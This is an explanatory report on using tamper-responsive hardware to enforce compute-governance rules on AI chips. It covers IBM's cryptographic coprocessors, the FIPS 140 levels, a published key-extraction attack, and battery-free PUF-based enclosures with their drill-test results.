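# Tamper-responsive hardware as a way to enforce rules on AI chips

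## What tamper response is and what it would have to do on an AI chip

Tamper-responsive hardware detects physical attacks and reacts automatically, usually by erasing the secret keys it holds and sometimes by permanently disabling itself. Banks have used it for decades in the computers that protect card PINs, and the card terminals on shop counters contain a cheaper version. More recently, AI policy researchers have proposed adding it to the chips that train and run AI models. They want to enforce rules on those chips even when a chip's owner tries to break the rules. The rules could cover who may use the chips, in which country and for how much computation.

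### Why AI chips attract rules

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, most of which is multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor handles a few streams of instructions at a time, while an accelerator does thousands of small calculations at once. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, originally made for video games. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, together with accelerators from Google, Amazon and Huawei, account for the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power.

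Few companies can make such chips. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cites industry estimates that give Nvidia around 80% of the market for high-end data-centre chips, and *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts the company's share of all AI computing power at about three-fifths. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain that depends on a handful of firms, with Nvidia dominant in design, TSMC of Taiwan in fabrication and the Dutch company ASML in manufacturing equipment. It also reports that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would not affect most other electronics. Ownership is concentrated too, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of AI computing power at the end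 of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

This concentration is the starting point of compute governance, the idea of steering AI development through rules on the chips and data centres it needs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that make computing power convenient to regulate. It is detectable, because large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because governments can restrict who gets the chips. It is also quantifiable, because one can count the operations used to train a model. Data and algorithms are much harder to ration, since anyone can copy them.

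Current rules mostly apply before a chip reaches its user or rely on what the user reports. The United States bans exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but the ban gives officials no way to track a chip after its sale. Koh reports that US authorities have been examining whether a Singapore-based company helped divert chips to China. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but Ansari notes that regulators have no independent technical way to check the figure a developer reports.

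An alternative is to build the rule into the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how this might work. A chip could report what computation it had performed, or stop working unless its owner regularly renewed an operating licence. It could also report its approximate location, which is the subject of the US Chip Security Act. CNAS argued that because a few allied countries control the supply chain, only they would have to agree for every leading chip to carry the mechanism.

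That leverage may not last. Ansari cites estimates that the harder mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation. Start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, so no single data centre stands out. The case for rules in chips is therefore strongest for the largest training runs, which O'Gara and colleagues put at more than 100,000 high-end GPUs.

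### Why firmware and keys are not enough

Firmware is the low-level code that starts a device and controls its parts. A chip with secure boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, and that firmware could require an operating licence. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, the licence is a short signed message. It names one chip, so other chips can't use it, and it carries a number that rises with each new licence, so nobody can reuse an old one. When the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. Forging a licence would require the issuer's private key.

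It is easier for the chip's owner to attack the circuits that check the signature, which sit in the owner's own building, than to break the cryptography. The count of permitted operations, the chip's stored identity and the result of the check are all physical states of the silicon, so an owner who can alter the circuits does not need to forge a signature. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that secure boot is harder to bypass than a software lock but does not fully withstand physical attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that a firmware lock its authors had proposed earlier has a similar weakness, because a sophisticated attacker could concentrate on a single point of failure.

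Secret keys raise a similar difficulty. In a location check, servers at known places send the chip a challenge and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the sender is close by. The chip signs the reply with a private key to show it is the right chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that an adversary with physical access could extract this key. A reply would then prove only that some holder of the key was near the server. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by measurable quirks of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Such a fingerprint would help a regulator tell chips apart, but it would not stop a chip from working in the wrong place.

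Chips have these weaknesses largely because their designers had other attackers in mind. Much of the work on chip security has aimed to protect users' secrets from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues observe that under a usage rule, the users themselves could be the attackers. A trusted execution environment, for example, is a walled-off part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine. Current versions depend on trust that people with physical access will not attack them, according to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024).

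### Resistance, evidence, detection and response

Tamper resistance makes physical interference difficult. For example, a screw with an unusual head keeps out anyone without the matching tool. Tamper evidence means that interference leaves traces an inspector can find afterwards, as with the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle. Tamper detection senses interference while it happens. Many burglar alarms do this with a small switch under the cover of the control box. Tamper response is an automatic reaction to detected interference. Some cash boxes that guards carry between banks spray the notes with ink when a robber forces the lid.

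Tamper evidence needs no power supply, but it is useless unless someone inspects the device. Tamper detection and response don't depend on inspection, but the sensors have to keep working while the device is unplugged or in transit, which usually requires a battery.

Writers on AI chips also use the word "tamper-proof", but rather loosely. O'Gara and colleagues reserve it for protection that no relevant attacker has the capability and budget to defeat, and call a measure tamper-resistant if defeating it is too expensive for some of those attackers but not all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies "tamper-proof" to chips that lose their capabilities when someone tampers with them. This is a tamper response, but the label doesn't specify how reliably it would work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025)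 lists anti-tamper hardware among the field's unsolved problems.

Some commercial security modules respond to tampering with zeroization, the rapid erasure of the secret keys they hold. A chip that has lost its signing key can no longer produce an attestation, which is a signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. In a side-channel attack, the attacker learns secrets from a device's timing, power use or emissions. In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the device, for example by changing its supply voltage, to cause a useful error, such as accepting an invalid signature. Some attacks of both kinds leave the casing intact, so an enclosure that senses only cutting or drilling would miss them.

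Zeroization protects secrets well, but an AI chip may still be able to run computations without its keys. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend different responses for different purposes. If the aim is to keep data confidential, the device should delete the data and keys and reveal the tampering. If the aim is to prevent forbidden use, the device has to permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker reaches the logic that enforces the rule. Erasing a key achieves this only if the key unlocks something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware. Even then, a single leaked copy of that firmware could undo the protection on every chip of the same type.

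### Covert and overt adversaries

In computer security, an adversary is anyone who tries to defeat a mechanism, including an otherwise law-abiding company. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to go unnoticed, while an overt one does not mind being noticed. CNAS adds a milder case, the minimally adversarial setting, in which attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery.

Petrie and Aarne treat AI companies under domestic regulation as covert adversaries. A company's employees might talk, so a plot would probably have to stay small, though Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of people took part in the modifications that let Volkswagen's cars pass emissions tests. A state that has signed a treaty is also a covert adversary as long as it wants others to believe that it complies, but it can use far more people and better tools than a company can.

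Evidence of tampering may be enough against opponents of this sort. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspections in which inspectors choose a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, get access to them from the data centre's operator, and check them for tampering. If the operator has altered a fraction *f* of the chips and the inspectors examine *n*, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, assuming inspectors always recognise the traces. With 1% of the chips altered, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of discovery, and the size of the data centre hardly matters. The chance drops to 78% if inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine. It drops much further if cheating requires very few chips. With ten altered out of 100,000, a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including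 one. The operator could also keep a small number of chips from being inspected by reporting them as lost.

All of this assumes an owner who fears the consequences of being discovered. A government that has decided to abandon a treaty can shut the inspectors out, and the buyer of a smuggled chip faces no inspections. In both cases, broken seals would record the tampering, but the chips would keep computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a rule-checking processor, a design called flexHEG. It gives two examples of actors who cannot be deterred: terrorist organisations that are indifferent to punishment and powerful states that can resist it. Unless the enclosure is impossible to open, only a tamper response can stop such an owner, because opening the device then destroys what the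 owner wanted from it.

How much this matters for states is disputed. Ansari argues that tamper evidence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, is the right standard even for governments with specialised laboratories, because attacking thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible. Petrie and Aarne are less confident. They argue that a state openly breaking the rules might assign thousands of experts to find flaws, then turn a successful method into a routine. The disagreement depends mainly on the cost of defeating each additional chip, which Petrie and Aarne call difficult to estimate. Ansari's standard also assumes that the government still cares about being caught, so it suits verifying a treaty better than enforcing one against a party that has withdrawn.

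A tamper response doesn't guarantee protection either, because an attacker with many identical chips can ruin some of them while learning how to open the rest.

### Four questions for comparing devices

Tamper-responsive systems have been in use for decades, but a bank's key store and a hall full of GPUs are different enough that success with one may mean little for the other. Much depends on whether the designers want to keep out a thief or the device's own owner. An owner who wants the protection will guard the room and replace the battery, while one who resents it can work on the device in private for months and has legitimate reasons, such as repairs, for opening it. Designers have to treat an AI chip's owner as an attacker if the purpose is to enforce usage rules, but as an ally if it is to stop spies from copying a model.

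How many false triggers (responses without any tampering) an operator will accept depends on what the owner loses each time. Restoring keys that are backed up elsewhere takes some time, but a disabled accelerator cannot be recovered, and losing it may interrupt the work of the chips around it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate of false alerts per chip could cause real trouble in a cluster of thousands.

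Tamper response might also have to work on a very large number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that this capacity tripled during 2025. Some rules can tolerate failures on some chips. A limit on giant training runs can still work after a few hundred chips are compromised, because a violator would need many thousands. But Petrie and Aarne point out that one compromised chip can be enough to break a promise to keep a model's weights secret.

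Finally, it matters how much an attacker gains from one successful break. In the best case for the defender, the attacker gains the use of one chip and must repeat the whole effort for the next. In the worst case, the attacker gains a secret shared by all the chips, or a method cheap enough to use on a whole fleet. Designers can limit the gain by giving each chip its own key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also proposes putting thousands of separate authorisation checks on every chip, so that defeating one of them achieves little. For Petrie and Aarne, a usage rule is secure enough when circumventing it would cost most actors more than they would gain. By that standard, the cost of breaking the thousandth chip matters more than whether a laboratory can break one.

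## Hardware security modules: the IBM cryptographic coprocessors

A hardware security module (HSM) is a protected computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. Banks use HSMs to protect card PINs, and the keys stay hidden from the banks' own staff and ordinary servers. IBM has sold one family of these devices since the 1990s and has published a good deal about how they work.

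The first, the IBM 4758, went on sale in August 1997. In *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, Smith and Weingart (1998) describe how their team designed it. The 4758 was a card that plugged into a server and held an ordinary PC processor of the time, 4 megabytes of working memory and 8.5 kilobytes of battery-backed memory for secrets. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes it as the leading commercial cryptographic processor of the early 2000s. IBM followed it with the 4764, 4765, 4767, 4769 and the current 4770.

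A bank that buys such a card wants the protection to work, but Smith and Weingart also planned for owners who would not want it to. One of their examples is electronic cash, where a card stores its holder's balance and the holder would profit from changing it.

### The mesh and the potting

Smith and Weingart doubted that any affordable form of tamper resistance or tamper evidence could withstand a dedicated attacker. They feared that someone could open a card, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. They also asked who would inspect the cards, since the user might be the attacker and the manufacturer might not want to be liable for wrongly declaring a card clean. This counts against Ansari's view that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI chips, although treaty inspectors, unlike a card's user, would at least be motivated to find tampering.

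The 4758 therefore relies on tamper response, and its tamper resistance serves mainly to ensure that an intruder triggers the response. The designers wrapped the circuit board in several layers of flexible sheet. Each layer carries a mesh of fine conducting lines, and a monitoring circuit detects breaks, short circuits, changes in conductivity and contact between layers. An ordinary connector would have left a hole in the wrapping, so a thin flexible cable runs out between the folds instead.

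The wrapped package sits in potting, a material that hardens around it. The conducting lines are non-metallic and closely resemble the potting in appearance and chemistry, so they are hard to find, and the potting is hard to remove without damaging them. Weingart notes in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a survey from 2000, that copper lines on a rigid circuit board would cost much less but give only moderate security, partly because their regular spacing makes them easier to locate. A grounded metal shield encloses the whole package and reduces electromagnetic signals that leak out.

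### Temperature, voltage and radiation

An attacker could also leave the mesh intact and push the card into conditions that make its circuits malfunction. To counter this, Weingart proposes defining a safe operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the designer knows that the circuit works correctly. Component makers publish limits for their parts but often leave out combinations, such as a high temperature together with a low supply voltage. The designer has to work out the envelope for the whole device and add sensors that detect when conditions leave it.

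Some departures from normal operating conditions are harmless, such as the drop in voltage when someone switches the server off, and the card should simply stop. Others are dangerous enough to justify erasing the keys. The security policy that IBM (2023) filed for the 4770 calls these soft and hard tamper events and gives a threshold for each.

| Condition | Soft event: the card stops but keeps its keys | Hard event: the card erases its keys and never works again |
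|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Below 0 °C | Below −38 °C |
| High temperature | Above 83 °C | Above 90 °C |
| Low voltage | Below 4.76 V on the 5 V supply | Below 2.4 V on the battery |
| High voltage | Above 5.89 V on the 5 V supply | Above 6.28 V on the 5 V supply, or above 4.2 V on the 3.3 V supply or the battery |
| Penetration of the mesh | None | Any detected penetration |

A very rapid temperature change also counts as a hard event. The 4758 had a sensor for ionizing radiation and circuits that kept its clock signal regular so that nobody could cause processor errors by adding or removing pulses.

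These sensors can't distinguish an attack from an accident. Smith and Weingart note that cold storage or a bungled battery change can erase a card that no one has attacked. They consider such false triggers more or less inevitable, because a device must respond before it is clear whether an attack will succeed.

### Erasing the keys

The 4758 stores its secrets in static RAM, which holds data only while it has power, so cutting the power is normally enough to erase them. Flash memory and disks keep their contents without power, which can help a thief, and erasing them takes longer and requires working circuits. A small battery powers the static RAM when the server is off and also runs the tamper sensors.

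When the sensors detect tampering, a circuit shorts the memory's power line to ground, which engineers call a crowbar. It also isolates the memory's other lines so no stray current can preserve the data. It does both without the processor, which an attacker may already have disabled. The circuit then holds the rest of the card in reset.

The alternative is to overwrite the memory with new values. Weingart reports that government specifications have favoured this method, but points out that a card under attack may not have reliable power for long enough to finish. The 4770 overwrites its keys, which it stores in a fast-erasing memory that IBM says clears in less than a millisecond.

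Erasure must be fast because an attacker who disables the erasing circuit before it finishes can keep whatever is still in memory. Weingart's survey lists attacks with shaped explosive charges, which can pierce a package before the circuits inside have time to respond.

Erasure also has to be complete. Chilled static RAM can hold its contents for seconds or hours without power, and radiation can fix them in place, so some of the card's sensors are there to make sure that erasure works. Memory that stores the same value for years can also retain a trace of it, so Weingart recommends regularly scrambling or inverting long-lived data. He considers physical destruction the only completely reliable way to erase data, and designers usually reserve it for the most sensitive uses.

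The card needs only 8.5 kilobytes of this memory because it holds just keys and a few other critical values. The card can encrypt everything else and store it in its flash memory or on the server's disk, and that data becomes unreadable once the key is gone. The key to an AI chip's firmware would be just as small.

### What the owner has to do next

The secrets erased by the tamper response include the private key that the card uses to prove its identity. Each 4758 generates this key at the factory, inside the finished enclosure, and a certification authority there signs a certificate for the matching public key. A valid signature from the card therefore lets someone verify remotely that the card is genuine and that its tamper response has never been triggered.

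After a hard tamper event, the 4770 can't start, because its start-up code needs the erased secrets, so the owner has to install another card. IBM's policy describes a way to recover the users' keys. The server stores these keys in encrypted form, and administrators can split the key that encrypts them into shares and export those separately, so that no one person holds all of it. Loading enough of the shares into a new card makes the stored keys usable again. A bank that has kept enough shares therefore loses no data, though it has to spend time and money replacing the card.

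Smith and Weingart looked for a way to revive a card after a false trigger, but an erased card no longer has any secret that distinguishes it from a forgery. An attacker who has opened a card knows everything about it and could build an altered one that passes any test. Smith and Weingart called the problem "basically unsolvable". Their compromise allowed a trusted authority to revive a card, but only with a new certificate warning that the card had been through the procedure. The product's support team decided not to offer this option.

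The same problem would arise with AI accelerators. Their owners would lose more from each false trigger, so they would press harder for a reset procedure. A cheating owner could try to use any such procedure to pass off an altered chip as one that had triggered falsely.

### The FIPS 140 levels

Buyers can't test an enclosure without destroying it, so they mostly rely on certificates. The main standard is FIPS 140, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for cryptographic devices. Accredited laboratories test each device, and NIST reviews their reports. The standard has four levels.

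Level 1 requires only ordinary production-quality components. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that show damage. At level 3 the device must be difficult to get into and, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, must erase sensitive data if it detects tampering. If the device has a removable cover, a switch can trigger the erasure when the cover comes off. IBM sold one version of the 4758 at this level, which relied mainly on a cover contact instead of the mesh.

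Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys. It also requires protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages. Under the second edition of the standard, FIPS 140-2, a manufacturer could meet this second requirement either with sensors that shut down or erase the device, or with laboratory tests showing that extreme conditions did not compromise its security. The current edition, FIPS 140-3, allows either approach at level 3 but requires the sensors at level 4. The 4770 already has them, as the thresholds in IBM's policy show.

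*Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* reports that the 4758 earned the world's first level 4 certificate. Several of its successors have also reached level 4, but their certificates have recently lost much of their value. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving all FIPS 140-2 certificates to its Historical List. The devices keep running, but *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* notes that US federal agencies "should not include" historical modules in new purchases.

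hackidle, an independent copy of NIST's data, had 1,084 active modules in mid-April 2026. By late November NIST listed 771 active certificates, and the retirement probably explains most of the drop. The public list does not show security levels, so it gives no count of level 4 devices. IBM's own cards show what happened near the top of the scale, though. The 4767 had already become historical, as NIST's *Certificate #3164* records. sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* (2021) and NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) both give 21 September 2026 as the expiry date, for the 4769 and the 4770 respectively. On 30 November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* still had both versions of the 4770 under review for FIPS 140-3.

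The 4770 therefore appears to have no active certificate, although its mesh works as well as it did in the summer. A law that made AI chips depend on certified enclosures would need to allow for such gaps in certification.

### An attack that never touched the enclosure

In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from a 4758 without opening it. They attacked the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the IBM software that many banks ran on the card. CCA offers commands for tasks such as importing keys and checking PINs. Bond and Clayton found that a sequence of permitted commands could leak keys the software was supposed to protect.

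The attack required less than half an hour of access to the card, the privileges of one insider, a programmable circuit board costing about $1,000 and roughly two days of computation. It could extract all the keys that CCA held for DES and triple DES, the encryption methods that banks then relied on. The tamper sensors had nothing to detect, because the card was intact and executing valid commands. IBM fixed the flaw with a new version of CCA in early 2002.

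Smith and Weingart assumed that any rewritable program on the card might "behave arbitrarily badly", so they gave the card a hardware lock that they called a trust ratchet. When the card restarts, a small separate controller sets a counter to zero. Each stage of the start-up code raises the counter before it hands over to the next stage, and no software can lower it. The controller blocks access to the most sensitive memory once the counter has passed a certain value, so even a hostile operating system can't read the key that proves the card's identity.

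The ratchet could not have protected CCA's keys, because a banking program needs access to its keys, and CCA's own commands leaked them.

The level 4 certificate was consistent with all of this because it covered much less than a buyer might have assumed. The record of the original certificate, as reproduced by Cryptsoft, lists only "Miniboot Layers 0 and 1", the start-up code. When IBM had the card validated together with an operating system, the card kept level 4 for physical security but received only level 3 overall (Cryptsoft, 2000). Neither certificate covered CCA.

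IBM's policy for the 4770 covers an application and everything beneath it, but only in the exact versions it lists. Any other firmware requires a separate validation, so an owner may have to give up certification to install an urgent fix.

The episode means that if an AI chip had a good enclosure, the obvious target would be its rule-checking software. That software would have to accept licences, updates and workloads from an owner who can experiment with them freely. Its flaws would be easier to fix than those of a mesh, since IBM could fix CCA with an update. They would also be easier to exploit at scale, because an attack made up of commands can be repeated on every chip running the same version without damaging it.

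### How much the lack of a public break proves

In almost thirty years, nobody appears to have published a successful physical attack on the enclosure of any card in this line. This is encouraging, but how much it proves depends on who has tried and whether they would have disclosed a success.

If an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that someone has broken the enclosure, the absence of a published break should lower that estimate by an amount that depends on how often successful attackers publish. If they would publish 80% of the time, the probability falls to about 17%. If they would publish only 10% of the time, it falls only to about 47%. The second case seems closer to the truth for the most capable attackers, since thieves and intelligence agencies don't share academic researchers' desire to publish. Weingart wrote in 2000 that the US government had been working on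 physical security for more than 25 years and that its results remained classified.

Outsiders also have little information with which to judge the enclosure. IBM's public policy for the 4770 gives the temperature and voltage thresholds but does not describe the layout of the mesh. Smith and Weingart suggested that a suspicious customer could buy several cards, open them and compare the contents with design documents supplied under a special contract. That would help show that IBM had built what it promised, but not how well the enclosure would resist a team with enough money to ruin hundreds of cards.

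The certificates help somewhat, because an outside laboratory has tested the device. But the laboratory tests against the standard's requirements, and an attacker can try something the standard does not cover. Weingart stressed that any assessment of physical security goes out of date and needs to be repeated regularly. Smith and Weingart had failed to break their own card, but still wrote that "no provable tamper-proof system exists".

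The cards' surroundings have also helped protect them. Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (1996) describes an earlier bank device, the VISA security module, that a service engineer with repeated access could have defeated. Banks were not concerned, because they kept the modules under observation in computer rooms and closely controlled service visits. The absence of known thefts is therefore partly due to good guards. Anderson and Kuhn were more worried about devices such as pay-TV cards, where an opponent has many copies and can work on them unsupervised. The owner of an AI data centre would also have many chips to work on without supervision, and would employ the guards.

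### The case against batteries

In *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, Obermaier and Immler (2018) accept that battery-backed monitoring has the major advantage of detecting and responding to an attack immediately, but they argue that designers should put more effort into enclosures that need no battery.

Their main technical objection is that a circuit running on a small battery cannot measure very sensitively. A 1,000 milliamp-hour battery that has to last five years in an unplugged device can supply an average of about 23 microamps, shared between the memory and all the sensors. A small indicator light uses several hundred times as much. With so little current, detecting a broken line is much easier than measuring small changes in a line's electrical properties, so a careful attacker is more likely to go undetected.

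Weingart had faced a similar problem years earlier. The best way to guard against radiation is to measure the total dose over time, but no available sensor was small and cheap enough. Designers instead had to measure the intensity at each moment and choose a compromise threshold.

Obermaier and Immler also object that a battery adds weight, makes the device less robust, rules out long storage and complicates shipping. IBM's cards illustrate most of these problems. The 4758 receives its secrets at the factory, so it has to stay within its safe temperature range all the way to the customer. Smith and Weingart accepted this restriction because a card shipped without secrets could be altered in transit undetected. The 4770 treats a battery voltage below 2.4 volts as an attack and permanently disables itself. IBM tells owners to check for a low battery as often as possible and to replace it as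 soon as possible.

These burdens are modest in a bank's computer room, and IBM's current model still has the battery. They would be greater for AI accelerators, which may spend months unplugged in warehouses, on ships or in a reseller's stock. An owner couldn't escape the rules by letting the battery run out, because that would permanently disable the chip. But an honest owner who left spare chips in storage too long would lose them too.

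## Enclosures that need no battery: PUF covers and radio sensing

*The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* presents the physical unclonable function (PUF) as the alternative to batteries. A PUF is a circuit or material with random manufacturing variations that a device measures to produce a key. If the enclosure itself is the PUF, the device doesn't have to store its main key, because it can measure the enclosure and regenerate the key each time it starts. An intruder who damages the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key, even if the power was off during the attack.

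Much of the published work on such enclosures comes from the Fraunhofer institute AISEC near Munich, the Technical University of Munich and DSO National Laboratories in Singapore.

### Turning a cover into a key

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-documented prototype, a flexible-circuit cover that measures 14 by 14 centimetres and fits over one side of a circuit board. The cover contains two layers of copper lines, with 16 electrodes in each layer and a thin plastic film between them. Each crossing between lines in different layers forms a tiny capacitor, a pair of conductors that can hold electric charge. Each electrode crosses each one in the other layer about 1,800 times, which gives the pair a combined capacitance of about 50 picofarads. Etching never produces exactly the same line twice, so this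 capacitance varies slightly within a cover and from one cover to the next.

To derive the key, a circuit under the cover first compares neighbouring electrodes. It drives two of them with opposite signals, so what they have in common cancels and only the difference remains. This gives 128 values per cover. Across 115 covers, the values had a standard deviation of 29.6 femtofarads, less than a thousandth of the capacitance. The noise was much smaller, at 1.7 femtofarads for a single measurement and about 0.5 after averaging ten.

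Next, the circuit quantizes each value by sorting it into an interval and keeping only the interval's number, called a symbol. Immler and colleagues used 40 intervals, each about 6.6 femtofarads wide. Noise could push a value near the edge of its interval into the next one, so at the factory the device also records how far each value lies from the middle of its interval. Suppose a value is 15.0 and its interval runs from 13.2 to 19.8. The middle is 16.5, so the device records a correction of 1.5. If a later measurement gives 15.9, adding the correction gives 17.4, which is still in the interval. If damage has moved the value to 23.0, the corrected value is 24.5, which is outside the interval, so the symbol changes.

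Noise and heat will still change a few symbols, and a key with a single wrong bit is useless, so the device also needs error correction. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi et al., 2022) uses a scheme that starts with a random secret. At the factory, the device encodes this secret as a longer string with built-in redundancy, combines the string with the cover's symbols and stores only the result. At each later start, it measures the cover again and uses the new symbols to undo the combination. If only a few symbols have changed, the device can use the redundancy to recover the secret exactly. It then uses the secret as a key to decrypt its other keys, which can unlock its firmware.

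### Why damage destroys the key with the power off

A switched-off device holds only encrypted data and the stored corrections, known as helper data. Drilling through the cover cuts some of the lines and permanently changes the capacitances along them. At the next start, too many symbols are wrong for the error correction to repair, and decryption fails. Unlike a battery-backed card, the device has nothing to erase while the power is off, so it doesn't have to react faster than the attacker.

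This advantage disappears once the device is running, because the decrypted secrets are then in ordinary memory. The cover then has to work like a conventional tamper response. The circuit keeps checking for broken lines and comparing the capacitances with their start-up values, and it erases the secrets if the capacitances differ too much. One pass over the whole cover takes about 38 milliseconds without averaging. The device also needs enough stored energy to finish erasing if someone cuts the power. Immler and colleagues left this energy storage outside their design.

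### The prototypes and the drill tests

The cover followed B-TREPID, a 2018 envelope that wraps around an entire circuit board. Garb and colleagues report measurements of 50 envelopes, each 18.5 by 9 centimetres, with the same number of electrodes as the cover. The envelope's values vary less than the cover's but respond to heat and damage in the same way. *FORTRESS*, a 2021 module, then addressed the problem of combining the separately developed parts into one envelope with an embedded sensor. The researchers had already shrunk the measuring circuit to a chip about 5 millimetres square, which is faster but less accurate than the original.

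The key's strength depends on its entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess. A key with 100 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as the results of 100 coin tosses. Garb and colleagues put the envelope's maximum at 560 bits. The cover provides about 535 bits with the 40 intervals described above. Both figures are for an undamaged enclosure, before error correction reduces the entropy.

The lines on both enclosures are 0.1 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres apart, so a hole 0.3 millimetres across must cut at least two electrodes. Immler and colleagues calculated that such a hole would change at least 23 of the 128 values and destroy at least 80 bits of entropy. When they drilled real covers, a single hole changed 47 symbols on one cover and nearly all of them on another. A 0.2-millimetre hole would still cut at least one line, but a 0.1-millimetre hole might not cut any.

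The cover did less well when the researchers repaired a 0.3-millimetre hole, which left only eight values wrong. An attacker who had somehow obtained all the other values would then have about 28 bits to guess, or roughly 200 million combinations, which a computer can try quickly. The test favoured the attacker, since the researchers knew the cover's values and could switch off its checks. A second measurement, of the absolute capacitances instead of the differences, still showed the tampering clearly. Immler and colleagues recommend custom materials that would make the lines harder to repair. They aimed for security comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, one level below that of IBM's cards.

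### What a damaged cover still gives away

Error correction repairs wrong symbols whatever caused them, so a code that corrects errors from heat may also correct some of the errors caused by drilling. Garb and colleagues approached this problem using the wiretap channel, a model Wyner introduced in 1975. A sender wants to reach a receiver while an eavesdropper listens over a noisier line, and with a suitable code, only the receiver can read the message. Here the receiver is the device measuring its intact cover, with some errors from noise and heat. The eavesdropper is an attacker who measures the same cover after drilling through it, which adds errors from the damage.

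Garb and colleagues simulated 100,000 responses, based on measurements of real covers, and worked out which of the code's 128 positions the device and an attacker could each read. With eight intervals, or three bits per symbol, the device could reliably read 102 positions, which hold 306 bits. The attacker could read 22 of these too, so the code fills them with random values that reveal nothing. The other 80 were garbled to varying degrees for the attacker, who would still have to guess about 100 bits. At a billion billion guesses per second, trying every possibility would take about 40,000 years.

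This security depends on how often the device is allowed to fail to start. The 100-bit figure assumes that the device misreads each position at most about once in a million attempts. If one error in a thousand were acceptable, the attacker would have to guess 152 bits. Using 32 narrower intervals at the stricter error rate would leave only 59 bits, because noise and heat would make more of the device's symbol readings unreliable.

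Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, are less optimistic about the existing designs. Garb and colleagues had accepted some leakage through the helper data because it sits inside the enclosure, where an attacker can't easily reach it. Maringer and Hiller require that the helper data reveal nothing about the secret, and they prove that the helper-data schemes in earlier designs cannot reach the required security without such leakage. In one practical scenario, a cover would need at least 459 measured values for 128-bit security, and they show that 1,400 would be enough against the attacks they model. The prototypes have 128 values, so a production version would need several times as many, which is possible in principle because designers can add electrodes.

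### How much heat a cover can tolerate

The width of the intervals determines how much change a cover can tolerate. Immler and colleagues set it with a simple formula:

width = 2 × 3.29 × noise + 2 × drift

Drift here means the largest expected change from temperature. With noise of 0.5 femtofarads and drift of 1.7, the noise and drift terms each come to about 3.4 femtofarads, so half of the interval's width allows for temperature changes. Without that allowance, the cover would yield about 665 bits of entropy instead of 535. If the drift were 5.3 femtofarads, the intervals would have to be about 14 femtofarads wide, and damage that moved a value by less than 7 femtofarads would not change its symbol.

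It is not clear that 1.7 femtofarads is enough. Immler and colleagues based it on a representative group of values from a test of three covers between −20 °C and +60 °C. Garb and colleagues analysed temperature data from the same project and found that at 60 °C most values had moved by up to 9 femtofarads, and the largest change was 20. Their own code is designed only for +5 °C to +35 °C. This narrower range seems the safer guide to what the cover can do at present.

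Garb and colleagues also found that heating increased the standard deviation of the values by about 3 femtofarads, while a drilling attack increased it by about 10. These effects are distinguishable, but a wider temperature range or a smaller hole would reduce the gap.

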